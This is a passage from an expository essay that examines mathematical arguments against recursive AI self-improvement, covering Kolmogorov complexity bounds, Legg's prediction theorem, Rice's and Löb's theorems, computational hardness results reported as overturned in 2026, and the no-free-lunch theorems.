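where ⟨x,z⟩ is the pair. Suppose y is the 20-bit combination of a safe, x holds nothing about it, and z is a random guess. The guess is right about once in a million times, and then it gains 20 bits. A right guess adds 2⁻²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 1 to the average and the wrong guesses add almost 1 more, so the average is about 2. A constant of one bit covers this. The 2⁻ᵈ limit on the chance of gaining d bits, beyond the constant, follows from this inequality.

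Selection doesn't help if it happens inside the system. Levin's result holds for any combination of random and deterministic processing, so it covers a program that generates a million random variants of itself and keeps the one that does best on a built-in test, including the test itself. Natural selection is different because the environment affects which organisms survive, so each death adds information about the environment to the population.

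Vereshchagin describes one kind of process that does escape, although nobody could use it. An algorithm receives a number, say 1,000, runs every program of up to 1,000 bits in parallel, and lists each output as it appears. The list is complete once every program that will ever halt has done so, but nobody can tell when that has happened. The complete list has a complexity of around 1,000 bits, because a short program could use it to find a string that isn't on it, while the algorithm and the number 1,000 are very simple. The bound on Mₜ still holds, because the last output appears at a step so late that the step number also has about 1,000 bits of complexity.

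Levin also proposes a physical principle, which is a postulate, not a theorem. One example compares the library of all mathematical publications with the set of all true statements of arithmetic that have fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. The postulate predicts that the two share fewer bits of information than it takes to specify them both. If Levin is right, access to the physical world wouldn't help a program with this target either. The example also gives us reason to be cautious about what a lack of information implies, because mathematicians have become far more capable as that library grew, even though by this measure it still contains almost nothing about arithmetical truth as a whole.

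Zenil and colleagues accept Levin's results and say they set an upper limit without specifying a method. A program can start far below that limit, using little of the information it holds.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

McCabe also replied to de Blanc that Kolmogorov complexity isn't what matters for AI, because a billion PCs are vastly more useful than one PC but not vastly more complex. If the PCs are exact copies, describing all of them takes about 40 bits more than describing one, enough to write down the number 1,000,000,000. To argue that a program that gains no information also gains no ability, one therefore has to find an ability that does require complexity.

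The best candidate is in Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, however many mistakes it made before then. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

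Legg's theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every number m, any predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity at most m satisfies

K(p) > m − c.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the earlier bits, so p is wrong every time. Yet a program for this sequence needs only p and a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence up to complexity m, this one must have a complexity above m, and p must then have a complexity of nearly m or more. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because each bit can be whichever one p is less likely to guess. Legg adds that the result extends to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

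Let a predictor's range be the largest m for which it can learn every sequence of complexity up to m. Legg's theorem and the bound on Pₙ together imply that, if the successors of a closed program are predictors,

range of Pₙ < K(P₁) + K(n) + a constant.

This theorem is the strongest result in the information-theoretic case. It is about ability and requires no further premise. If P₁ has a complexity of eight million bits, then after a trillion generations the range of its successor is still at most about eight million and fifty bits, plus the constant.

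The theorem limits only universal prediction, however. Legg shows that a program can learn to predict some sequences more complex than itself. For example, a million coin flips followed by endless zeros form a sequence with a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it after roughly half a million mistakes. Other simple predictors can learn any repeating pattern, no matter how complex the repeated part is. A successor could become much better at predicting the sequences people care about while its range stayed the same.

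The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are also extremely slow to generate. Legg proves that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program generates reasonably fast, meaning that for all large enough n the nth bit appears within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one whose output matches. After 100 bits of data, that takes around 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A closed program of a few thousand bits could contain this predictor, so on sequences generated this fast it is limited by computing time, which K does not measure.

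Legg points out that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count time, because flipping a guess takes almost no computation. So a fast predictor that can learn all quickly generated sequences up to some complexity must itself be complex, in the sense that no short program computes its guesses quickly. This version of the theorem looks more realistic, but it can't be combined with the logarithmic bound to limit self-improvement, because that bound doesn't carry over to time-bounded complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a given number of steps). The short program for Pₙ has to rerun every generation, which takes as long as the original history did, so a successor's time-bounded complexity can be far higher than that of P₁.

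Legg shows that some predictors come close to the bound, with range m and complexity only slightly more than m. Such a predictor stores a number, h, which is how many programs of up to m bits generate infinite sequences. To guess the next bit, it runs all programs of up to m bits until h of them have produced enough output, then follows one that matches the data so far. The number h must contain about m bits of information, because otherwise the predictor would be simpler than Legg's theorem allows. A closed program whose complexity is much less than m therefore can't calculate h. A more complex program might not contain h, and it has no general way to calculate it, because that would require determining which programs run forever.

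Legg also derives a limit on what a program could prove about its successors. The argument uses a consistent formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof, that can express the statement that p has a range of at least m. For a given m, a search program can go through the system's proofs in order until one establishes this statement for some p, then output that p. The search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log m bits to specify m. If it succeeded for a large m, a program of complexity around log m would have produced a p of complexity around m, which is impossible. So beyond some value of m, which Legg puts on the order of 1,000, suitable predictors exist but the system can't prove that any of them is suitable. A self-improving program that accepted only successors with a proven range could not progress beyond that value.

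### The argument that atroyn posted

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a popular version of the pessimistic argument, posted by the Twitter user atroyn. Atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information. Atroyn argues that a more intelligent program, which predicts more of the world more accurately, expresses more of the world's complexity and so must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity itself. Recursive self-improvement would then require a program p₁ to output a more complex program p₂, which atroyn considers a contradiction.

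De Blanc's example shows that it isn't quite a contradiction, but this half of the argument is correct if the program is closed and "no more complex" is changed to "more complex by at most about log n bits".

Some commenters on the post object that the argument would also prove that evolution is impossible or that children can't learn. Evolution and children both take in information from outside. The objection works against atroyn's wording, which doesn't exclude outside information, but not against a version restricted to closed programs.

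The serious difficulty with the argument is its claim that a more intelligent program is more complex. The post replies that a worse predictor can easily be more complex than a better one. An ideal reasoner could follow a short rule, such as Solomonoff's method of giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, plus some scheme for approximating it, since the exact method isn't computable. Describing a poor reasoner can take any amount of information, because the description has to specify which mistakes it makes in which situations. A closed program's successor may well be no more complex than its parent, but it could still make fewer mistakes.

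One comment gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. The program p₁ stores a hundred observed points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. The program p₂ stores the starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. If each point consists of a time and two coordinates, and each number takes 32 bits, then p₁ stores 9,600 bits of data. p₂ stores only five numbers, or 160 bits, and predicts the path better. If p₁ can fit a parabola to its own data, it can write p₂ without outside help. The comment also describes a hypothetical program that bases its predictions on several megabytes of false data. Deleting the data would make that program simpler and better.

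### What the shortest-program assumption would prove

In defending the claim, atroyn calls p₁ the "minimal expression of intelligence at that level". One commenter notes that K(p₁) is the length of the shortest program equivalent to p₁, and that a different program might predict equally well and be much shorter. Other commenters read atroyn as assuming that p₁ is already the shortest program that predicts with at most a certain error.

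Part of the argument works under that assumption. A successor with a smaller error also meets the standard that P₁ met, so it can't be simpler than P₁, but it could be equally complex, or more complex by the small amount that the bound permits. Pₙ therefore predicts no better than the best program whose complexity exceeds K(P₁) by at most about log n bits.

How much an extra 50 bits could improve prediction depends on the task. If the task is to recall a telephone directory of random seven-digit numbers, each number takes about 23 bits, so 50 bits are enough for two more entries, and atroyn's conclusion is right for all practical purposes. If the task is to predict the binary digits of π, programs slightly too short to calculate π presumably do no better than chance in the long run, while one that is a few bits longer makes no mistakes. Atroyn must therefore also assume that error falls slowly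 as programs get longer, which is plausible for arbitrary facts but much less so for regularities that a short rule can capture.

There is also little reason to think a real program would start as the shortest for its level. Commenters point out that most programs aren't the shortest, and that the first self-improving program people write is unlikely to be. Nobody could check this in general, since K is uncomputable. Even the shortest program might do something that looks like self-improvement while it works out its answer. For example, the shortest program that plays Go at a high level might contain only the rules and a procedure for practising against itself.

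The logarithmic bound, Levin's inequalities and Legg's theorem are all proved. They show that a closed program's successors can't, except by luck, acquire more than a few bits of information about an arbitrary fact that the first program had no information about, and can't extend their range as universal predictors much beyond the first program's complexity. The conclusion that the successors can't get better at ordinary tasks also requires the premise that the first program already performs about as well as any program of its complexity could. The theorems don't support that premise, and it is false for a program that stores a hundred points when it could store the parabola that fits them.

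## The case from undecidable and computationally hard problems

A closed program can have all the information that determines an answer and still be unable to compute it. For example, a program's text and input determine whether it will ever stop, but no general method can tell which programs will. Another group of pessimistic arguments starts from such problems. If no program can solve a problem, no successor can either, however many times the program rewrites itself. These arguments are strongest when self-improvement itself depends on solving the problem, as it might if the problem were deciding whether a proposed successor is better.

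### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if that program halts, and halts if it doesn't. When given its own text, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

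In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide correctly, for all programs, whether they have such a property.

Some program Q can solve at least 90 of 100 given puzzles, a property that a program that never prints anything lacks. To find out whether an arbitrary program M halts on input x, we write a program R as follows.

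```
run M on x and ignore whatever it prints
read a puzzle
do with the puzzle exactly what Q would do
```

If M halts, R goes on to run Q and solves as many puzzles as Q does, so R has the property. If M never halts, R prints nothing and solves no puzzles, so it lacks the property. A program that could decide whether any given R has the property could therefore decide whether any given M halts, which is impossible. If programs that print nothing have the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.

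Yampolskiy applies the theorem to systems that search through all possible programs for a better version of themselves. The search has to test each candidate, but no test can determine for every program whether it is, say, very intelligent.

A self-improving program doesn't need a test that is right about every program, though, because it can reject any candidate it can't assess. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, but it is easy to prove that the optimiser and its faster successor do. Similarly, a system could write its successors in a language where instructions can repeat only in loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, so every program halts. However, the system misses good programs outside the class it can check. Yampolskiy concedes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem with Rice's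 theorem.

The proof also depends on giving M unlimited time. Anyone can decide whether a program solves at least 90 of the 100 puzzles within an hour each by running it for at most 100 hours and counting the puzzles it solves. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this property, because it depends on speed as well as output, and it is usually the property people care about. The test doesn't guarantee anything about other puzzles, so a system that improves by testing will sometimes accept a worse successor, though it can still improve overall. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work on self-programming systems Yampolskiy describes, go further and say that such systems have to work by experiment because proofs of correctness aren't tractable.

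### Löb's theorem

A system that requires proof before modifying itself meets another obstacle when its successor also relies on proofs. Suppose a Gödel machine reasons in a formal system T and must show that a successor using T will accept only true statements. It would have to prove, for every statement S, that if T proves S, then S is true. By Martin Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular S only if T can prove S. If T could prove it for every S, it could prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't establish that its own proofs are reliable in general. Yampolskiy counts this as an obstacle because the parent can't verify in this way that modified versions will keep to the original goal. The parent might approve successors that use a weaker system than T, but each generation would then use a weaker system than the last. It can also prove something narrower, such as that a new sorting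 routine sorts correctly, without trusting everything the successor may later prove. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that chooses its successors by testing.

Yampolskiy also mentions the procrastination paradox, in which a system may put off a provably good change forever. If a change made tomorrow is as desirable and as likely as the same change made today, the system has no reason to make it today, and tomorrow it will be in the same position. Any small penalty for delay gives it a reason to act today. In Wang's model, for instance, the score is the expected number of steps to the target, so waiting always worsens the score.

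### Wiedermann's upper bound

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argues that cognitive systems form an infinite hierarchy. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Wiedermann sets an upper bound on human-level intelligence at Σ₂, a level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how they combine "there is" with "for every". The bottom level contains questions that a program can always settle, such as whether a given program halts within 1,000 steps. The next level, Σ₁, adds questions about whether there is a number that passes some mechanical check, such as whether there is a step at which a given program halts. Running the program will eventually confirm a yes, but if the answer is no, we may wait forever without finding out.

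A Σ₂ question has the form "Is there an x such that every y passes a check?" One example is whether a program runs forever on at least one input, which means there is an input x such that, for every number y, the program is still running after y steps. Someone who only runs the program cannot confirm even a yes answer. Each higher level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every", and contains questions that no lower level does.

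Wiedermann accepts that machines more powerful than Turing machines are possible in theory, but they would need information that no program can compute, so nobody can build them. Wiedermann therefore expects future machines to solve the problems people can solve, much faster and more reliably, but still within the limits that the upper levels impose.

This limit would be very loose even if the claim about human intelligence were right. Any ordinary program that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer is answering a question from the bottom level of the hierarchy, whether it is a slow program or the best possible successor. The hierarchy does not measure running time or how often a program guesses wrong. Someone who believes in Good's intelligence explosion could accept Wiedermann's conclusion in full, since "much faster and more reliably" covers most of what they expect.

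### A theorem against self-certification

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Majumdar argues that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way to score performance, and a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tools. An agent might then be required to pass 95% of the tasks, weighted by probability.

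Given these choices, whether an agent is general depends only on its behaviour, and some agents are general while others aren't. Majumdar concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can decide, for every agent, whether that agent is general. An agent therefore can't contain such a program and use it to check itself and its successors. Majumdar calls schemes for recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on agents certifying generality in this way.

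The theorem concerns a procedure that is right about all agents. It doesn't imply that an agent can never establish its own generality, or that of a particular successor it designed to be easy to assess. For any single agent, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct verdict, and the difficulty is knowing which one does.

Rice's argument also doesn't cover agents with a time limit, because it needs the program R, which begins by running M for as long as M takes. Suppose that every agent stops within its limit and that a program can calculate the probability of each task. A certifier can then run the agent on tasks until they cover 99.9% of the probability, and add up the probability of those that the agent passes. The remaining tasks can change the total by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the certifier is right about every agent except possibly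 those within 0.1 points of the 95% mark. Running more tasks can make this margin arbitrarily small.

Majumdar also gives the certifier the same kind of resource limit as the agent, so the real obstacle is the amount of computation required. An agent with one hour can't try a million one-hour tasks. But testing a successor on a random sample of 1,000 tasks gives an estimate of its pass rate that is within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve measurably on tasks it has observed and on finite benchmarks. That may be enough for a self-improving program with a suitable benchmark.

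### Self-models and accumulated errors

Yampolskiy suggests that the least complex system capable of recursive self-improvement may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. The difficulty of self-analysis might also grow faster than a program's ability, so that a program which could at first analyse itself completely would lose that ability as it improved. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle.

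A related argument holds that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the result of the simulation. If it writes the result to extra memory, that memory becomes part of the system, and the model has to include it too. Yampolskiy adds that the system may be unable to predict its own thoughts without thinking them first.

The memory argument shows that a system can't hold a complete model of its current state, including the model itself, and still have memory to spare, but self-improvement doesn't require such a model. Mahoney's counting program can print its whole text, and the optimiser improves itself by examining one loop at a time. A system with some spare memory can also test a new component on small problems, and it can install a faster way of multiplying numbers without predicting its future thoughts. Yampolskiy raises the possibility, without proof,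 that the difficulty of understanding grows faster than ability, but whether this happens depends on the system's design.

The argument from accumulated errors is harder to dismiss. Some bugs are difficult to find because they do no harm when they first appear. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations that build up over generations, until together they make the program malfunction or evaluate its successors incorrectly. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of adding an undetected fatal error, the chance of avoiding one is 37% over 100 rewrites and about one in 23,000 over 1,000 rewrites.

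These figures assume that the error rate stays the same and that no later version can repair the damage. If each version is only half as likely as the last to add such an error, starting from 1%, the total risk never exceeds 2%, even over infinitely many rewrites. A system that keeps its old versions and repeats the same tests can also return to an earlier version when harmless bugs combine into a harmful one. This safeguard fails if the tests themselves are faulty. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis raised this problem for the top-level structures that direct self-improvement, because no higher module evaluates changes to them. Keeping the tests fixed would prevent new faults in them but would not remove existing ones.

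### Problems that take too long

For many problems, a program can always find the answer given enough time, but no known method is fast. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying every possible set of 300.

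P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. For tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the one about groups of friends, a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the question of whether P equals NP.

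Self-improvement can be posed as an NP problem, such as finding a program of at most n bits that scores at least 90 on a test that runs quickly. If P equals NP and the algorithm for solving such problems is practical, a program could find good successors without trying every string of code. If P and NP differ, there may be no algorithm that finds such successors quickly for every test.

Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and any improvement will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. The first claim follows if it means that these problems can't be solved both exactly and quickly in the worst case. The second is nearly backwards, because a better algorithm can help much more than faster hardware. Suppose a program takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem with n variables. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about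 ten more variables in the same time. A new program that takes 2^(n/2) steps can handle twice as many variables on the old computer. Both programs take exponential time, so P ≠ NP is compatible with this improvement and many more like it.

Yampolskiy also cites proofs that, for some hard problems, knowing the best solution to a similar problem doesn't in general make it easier to find the best solution to a new one. That could matter for a program meant to reach the best possible design by adjusting a good one, but to improve, a program only has to find a design better than its last.

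### Hardness assumptions that failed in 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, would limit how many times a program could halve the exponent. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "A or B or not C". Under ETH, every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Software might reduce the exponent to n/2 or n/10, but could not reduce it below cn.

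In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), with a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in the new algorithm's running time is a constant times n log log n/√(log n), which is smaller than cn for any constant c > 0 once n is large enough. Refuting ETH also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic later released its own paper refuting ETH.

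Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two more assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. They had previously tried a similar approach with a different algebraic identity and failed.

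| Problem | Minimum time under the old assumption | New time | Input size needed for a real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn), for some c above zero | 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n) | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
| 3SUM | about n² | n^1.9992 | 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | about n³ | n^2.9995 | 2²⁰⁰⁰ points |

The size for 3-SAT comes from Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, which calculates the input size at which OpenAI's best algorithm stops simply trying every assignment. That size has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store such an input. For the other two problems, the table shows the input sizes at which n^0.0008 and n^0.0005 reach 2. At those sizes, the new algorithm would take half as long as the old one if their constant factors were equal. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow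 expects that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical solvers.

These results weaken the pessimistic case, but they give a self-improving program nothing it could use. They show that an argument from a widely believed assumption can fail because better software exists, not that the problems are easy. Fortnow points out that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had also used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but that argument no longer holds.

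For 3SUM and shortest paths, many of the supporting arguments turned into algorithms. Researchers would argue that a problem B was hard by showing how to use a fast method for B to solve a supposedly hard problem A. Once B turned out to be easier than expected, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could use the same steps to solve A faster. A single discovery therefore sped up dozens of problems, including some that compare tree-shaped data such as RNA structures.

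P versus NP remains open, and the evidence that the two classes differ was always better than the evidence for the assumptions that failed. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes written two years earlier on why people believed those assumptions. The main reason for 3SUM was that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm and failed. The same is true of P ≠ NP, but there is also a theorem that a fast method for one problem, satisfiability, would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For 3SUM, only 15 to 20 problems were known to be linked so that a much faster algorithm for any one would give much faster algorithms for the rest.

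Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, notes that P ≠ NP is missing from the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, "surely not for lack of trying". The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which strengthens Yampolskiy's argument. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. This rules out fast programs for finding such approximations only if P ≠ NP.

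### Limits that need no assumption

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Löb don't depend on any conjecture, and neither do some limits on running time. For example, no program can always work out who wins from a given chess position on an n by n board in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. This limit doesn't apply to the ordinary board, because a bound on growth doesn't determine how fast a program can be at one fixed size.

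Many other proved limits apply only to programs that work in a certain way. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that 3SUM takes on the order of n² steps for any method that gets information about the numbers only through simple comparisons involving three of them at a time. That theorem is still true, but the algorithm of Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoids this limit by converting the problem into one about triangles in a network and counting them with matrix multiplication. A self-improving program can change its method in the same way, so a limit on one kind of program needn't apply to its successors.

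In November 2026, AI systems proved two major limits of this restricted kind. One concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. Computing it with additions and multiplications takes more steps than any fixed power of the table's size, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't settle P versus NP.

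The other limit is on matrix multiplication, and its history resembles a self-improving program approaching a fixed point. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Gasarch, recounts how Google DeepMind reduced the exponent in the running time to just below 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. OpenAI then proved that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for two n by n matrices. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, while the school method uses a trillion multiplications, so no successor that works this way can reduce the count by a factor of more than 2,000. A program that manipulates the individual bits of the numbers might do better, because nobody has proved a corresponding limit for Boolean circuits.

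## The case from the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems cover all problems of a certain kind together, whereas a lower bound on matrix multiplication limits what successor programs can do on one problem. Critics of self-improvement cite the theorems to argue that no program is better than another in general. If the critics are right, a program that rewrites itself can only gain ability at some problems by losing ability at others.

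### The theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which concerns search. An unknown function assigns each point in a finite set a value from another finite set. A search method evaluates points one at a time, without repeats, and uses all earlier results to choose the next point. The measure of its performance may depend only on the values found and their order. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. On average, a method that always moves downhill finds the highest point as quickly as one that moves uphill or one that searches at random.

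The case of three points, a, b and c, is small enough to check by hand. Each point has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions, and the aim is to find a 1. Method 1 evaluates a, b and c in order. Method 2 evaluates c first, then a followed by b if c is 1, or b followed by a if c is 0.

| Values at a, b, c | Method 1 sees | Method 2 sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
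| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both methods find a 1 on the first look in four cases, by the second look in six, and by the third in seven. Each column contains the same eight sequences in a different order, and any other method would also produce these eight. Anyone who knows the method and the sequence of values can work out which points were looked at, and therefore the function. Different functions must then produce different sequences, and since there are as many sequences as functions, each sequence appears exactly once.

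A similar count applies to learning. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, and 19¹⁵ of them send 0 to each possible value. If all functions are equally likely, the observations give no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would guess, over any other value.

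### How critics apply it to self-improvement

Yampolskiy applies the theorem to a program that searches the space of possible minds for a better one. He argues that the search isn't feasible because the program has no information that would narrow the space. Suppose the space consists of all 1,000-bit programs, and each program's value is its score on some test. If every assignment of scores to programs is equally likely, finding a single best program takes about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ evaluations on average, and a cleverer search method would need just as many. Under that assumption, the theorem would prove that deliberate design can't do better than exhaustive search, which the size of the space alone doesn't prove.

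However, a program that can read its own code has more information than scores alone. The optimiser that moved a repeated calculation out of its loop didn't find that change by testing random programs. Similarly, Wolpert and Macready exclude some ordinary search techniques, such as branch and bound, because these techniques use knowledge of how the parts of a solution contribute to its value.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against an intelligence explosion. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control it, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes that move with the head. He also pointed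 to children who grew up without human culture and never developed human intelligence. If a mind has to fit its body, upbringing and surroundings, improving the mind alone will soon stop helping, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't by itself raise output.

This argument is more plausible than Yampolskiy's because it doesn't require every problem to be equally likely. A self-improving program might become very good at the problems its surroundings present and have no way to get better at others. But the support for this comes from the octopus and the children, not from the theorem. The theorem applies equally to all minds, so it can't show how specialised any particular one is.

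### The same argument one level up

Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems have structure and that a program can learn from experience which methods suit them. Their result also holds if the average is taken over "kinds of structure", meaning all the ways of making some functions more probable than others. Knowing that a problem has some structure therefore doesn't justify choosing one method over another unless the structure is known and the method uses it.

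Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for programs that learn how to learn. Suppose a program meets a series of problems and learns the complete answer to each one afterwards. Numbering every possible problem turns predicting the next problem into an ordinary prediction task, so the original counting argument applies. If all series are equally likely, even a thousand past problems carry no information about the next one.

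For self-improvement, this means that no rule for choosing modifications is better on average than any other. Suppose a program has compared two ways of rewriting itself, A and B, in ten rounds, and A won every time. After an eleventh round, the record will show either another win for A or a first win for B. If these two records are equally likely, a rule that picks the past winner does no better than one that picks the past loser. The program could rewrite the rule itself, but it would have to choose the new rule using the same uninformative record.

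Natural selection does not avoid the problem either. In a model that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number, and only those that return the same number survive. If the original population contains all functions in equal proportions, one creature in 6,859 survives the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Only one in 19 of these survivors will get the next new number right, which is no better than chance.

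A weaker obstacle remains even when problems are related. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) studies learners that have data from many tasks, some more relevant to the target than others. A learner that knows how closely the tasks are related can combine the right data and learn quickly, but one that has to infer this from the data alone can't match the best achievable rate in every setting, even with a very large sample for each task. This worst-case result doesn't rule out improvement in most settings.

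### When the theorem holds

The argument so far depends on treating all functions as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this assumption "misguided" for any real situation. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how far it can be weakened with the theorem still holding.

A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on it if and only if the set is closed under permutation. For example, the functions that have a single 1 among three points a, b and c form a closed set, and every method needs two looks on average to find the 1. If the 1 is never at c, the set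 is no longer closed, and looking at a, b and c in order takes 1.5 looks on average, while the reverse order takes 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. Shuffling never changes how many 1s a function has, so for each number of 1s, a closed set must contain either all the functions with that many 1s or none of them. With three points there are four such groups, which combine into 15 closed sets out of 255 possible sets. With eight points there are 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷.

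This count is less convincing than it looks, because treating all sets as equally likely is no better founded than treating all functions that way. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a better reason to think that real problems don't meet the condition. In most real problems, the values at neighbouring points can't differ as much as the highest and lowest values do. Shuffling can break this limit, just as shuffling the squares of a height map could put a summit next to the sea. A set of functions with such a limit therefore isn't closed under shuffling.

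Test scores for programs fail the condition too. Adding a comment to a program doesn't change what it does, so both versions get the same score on a test of behaviour. Shuffling the scores among programs would usually give the two versions different scores. So the assumption behind Yampolskiy's argument is false for any test of behaviour on which some programs do better than others.

If some functions are more probable than others, the theorem holds exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. Igel and Toussaint show that a distribution picked at random has probability zero of meeting this condition. This is compatible with Wolpert and Macready's point about kinds of structure, because almost every distribution favours some methods, but different distributions favour different ones. For example, it is best to check c last if the 1 is never at c,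 and to check a last if the 1 is never at a, so someone who knows only that the theorem doesn't apply doesn't know where to look first.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a related result for learning, using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The original theorem assumes a uniform distribution, so it doesn't apply when the entropy is known to be small. The paper proves a version for limited entropy, which holds under a condition on the amount of training data. Some structure therefore makes learning possible, but the learner still needs enough examples.

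### Exceptions that need no knowledge of the problem

*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem doesn't cover methods that look at the same point twice. A method that looks at a twice before trying b finds a 1 by its second look in only four of the eight cases, not six. Avoiding such repeats improves a method's average performance over all functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorems hold for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases, although this matters less for digital computers, which work with finitely many values.

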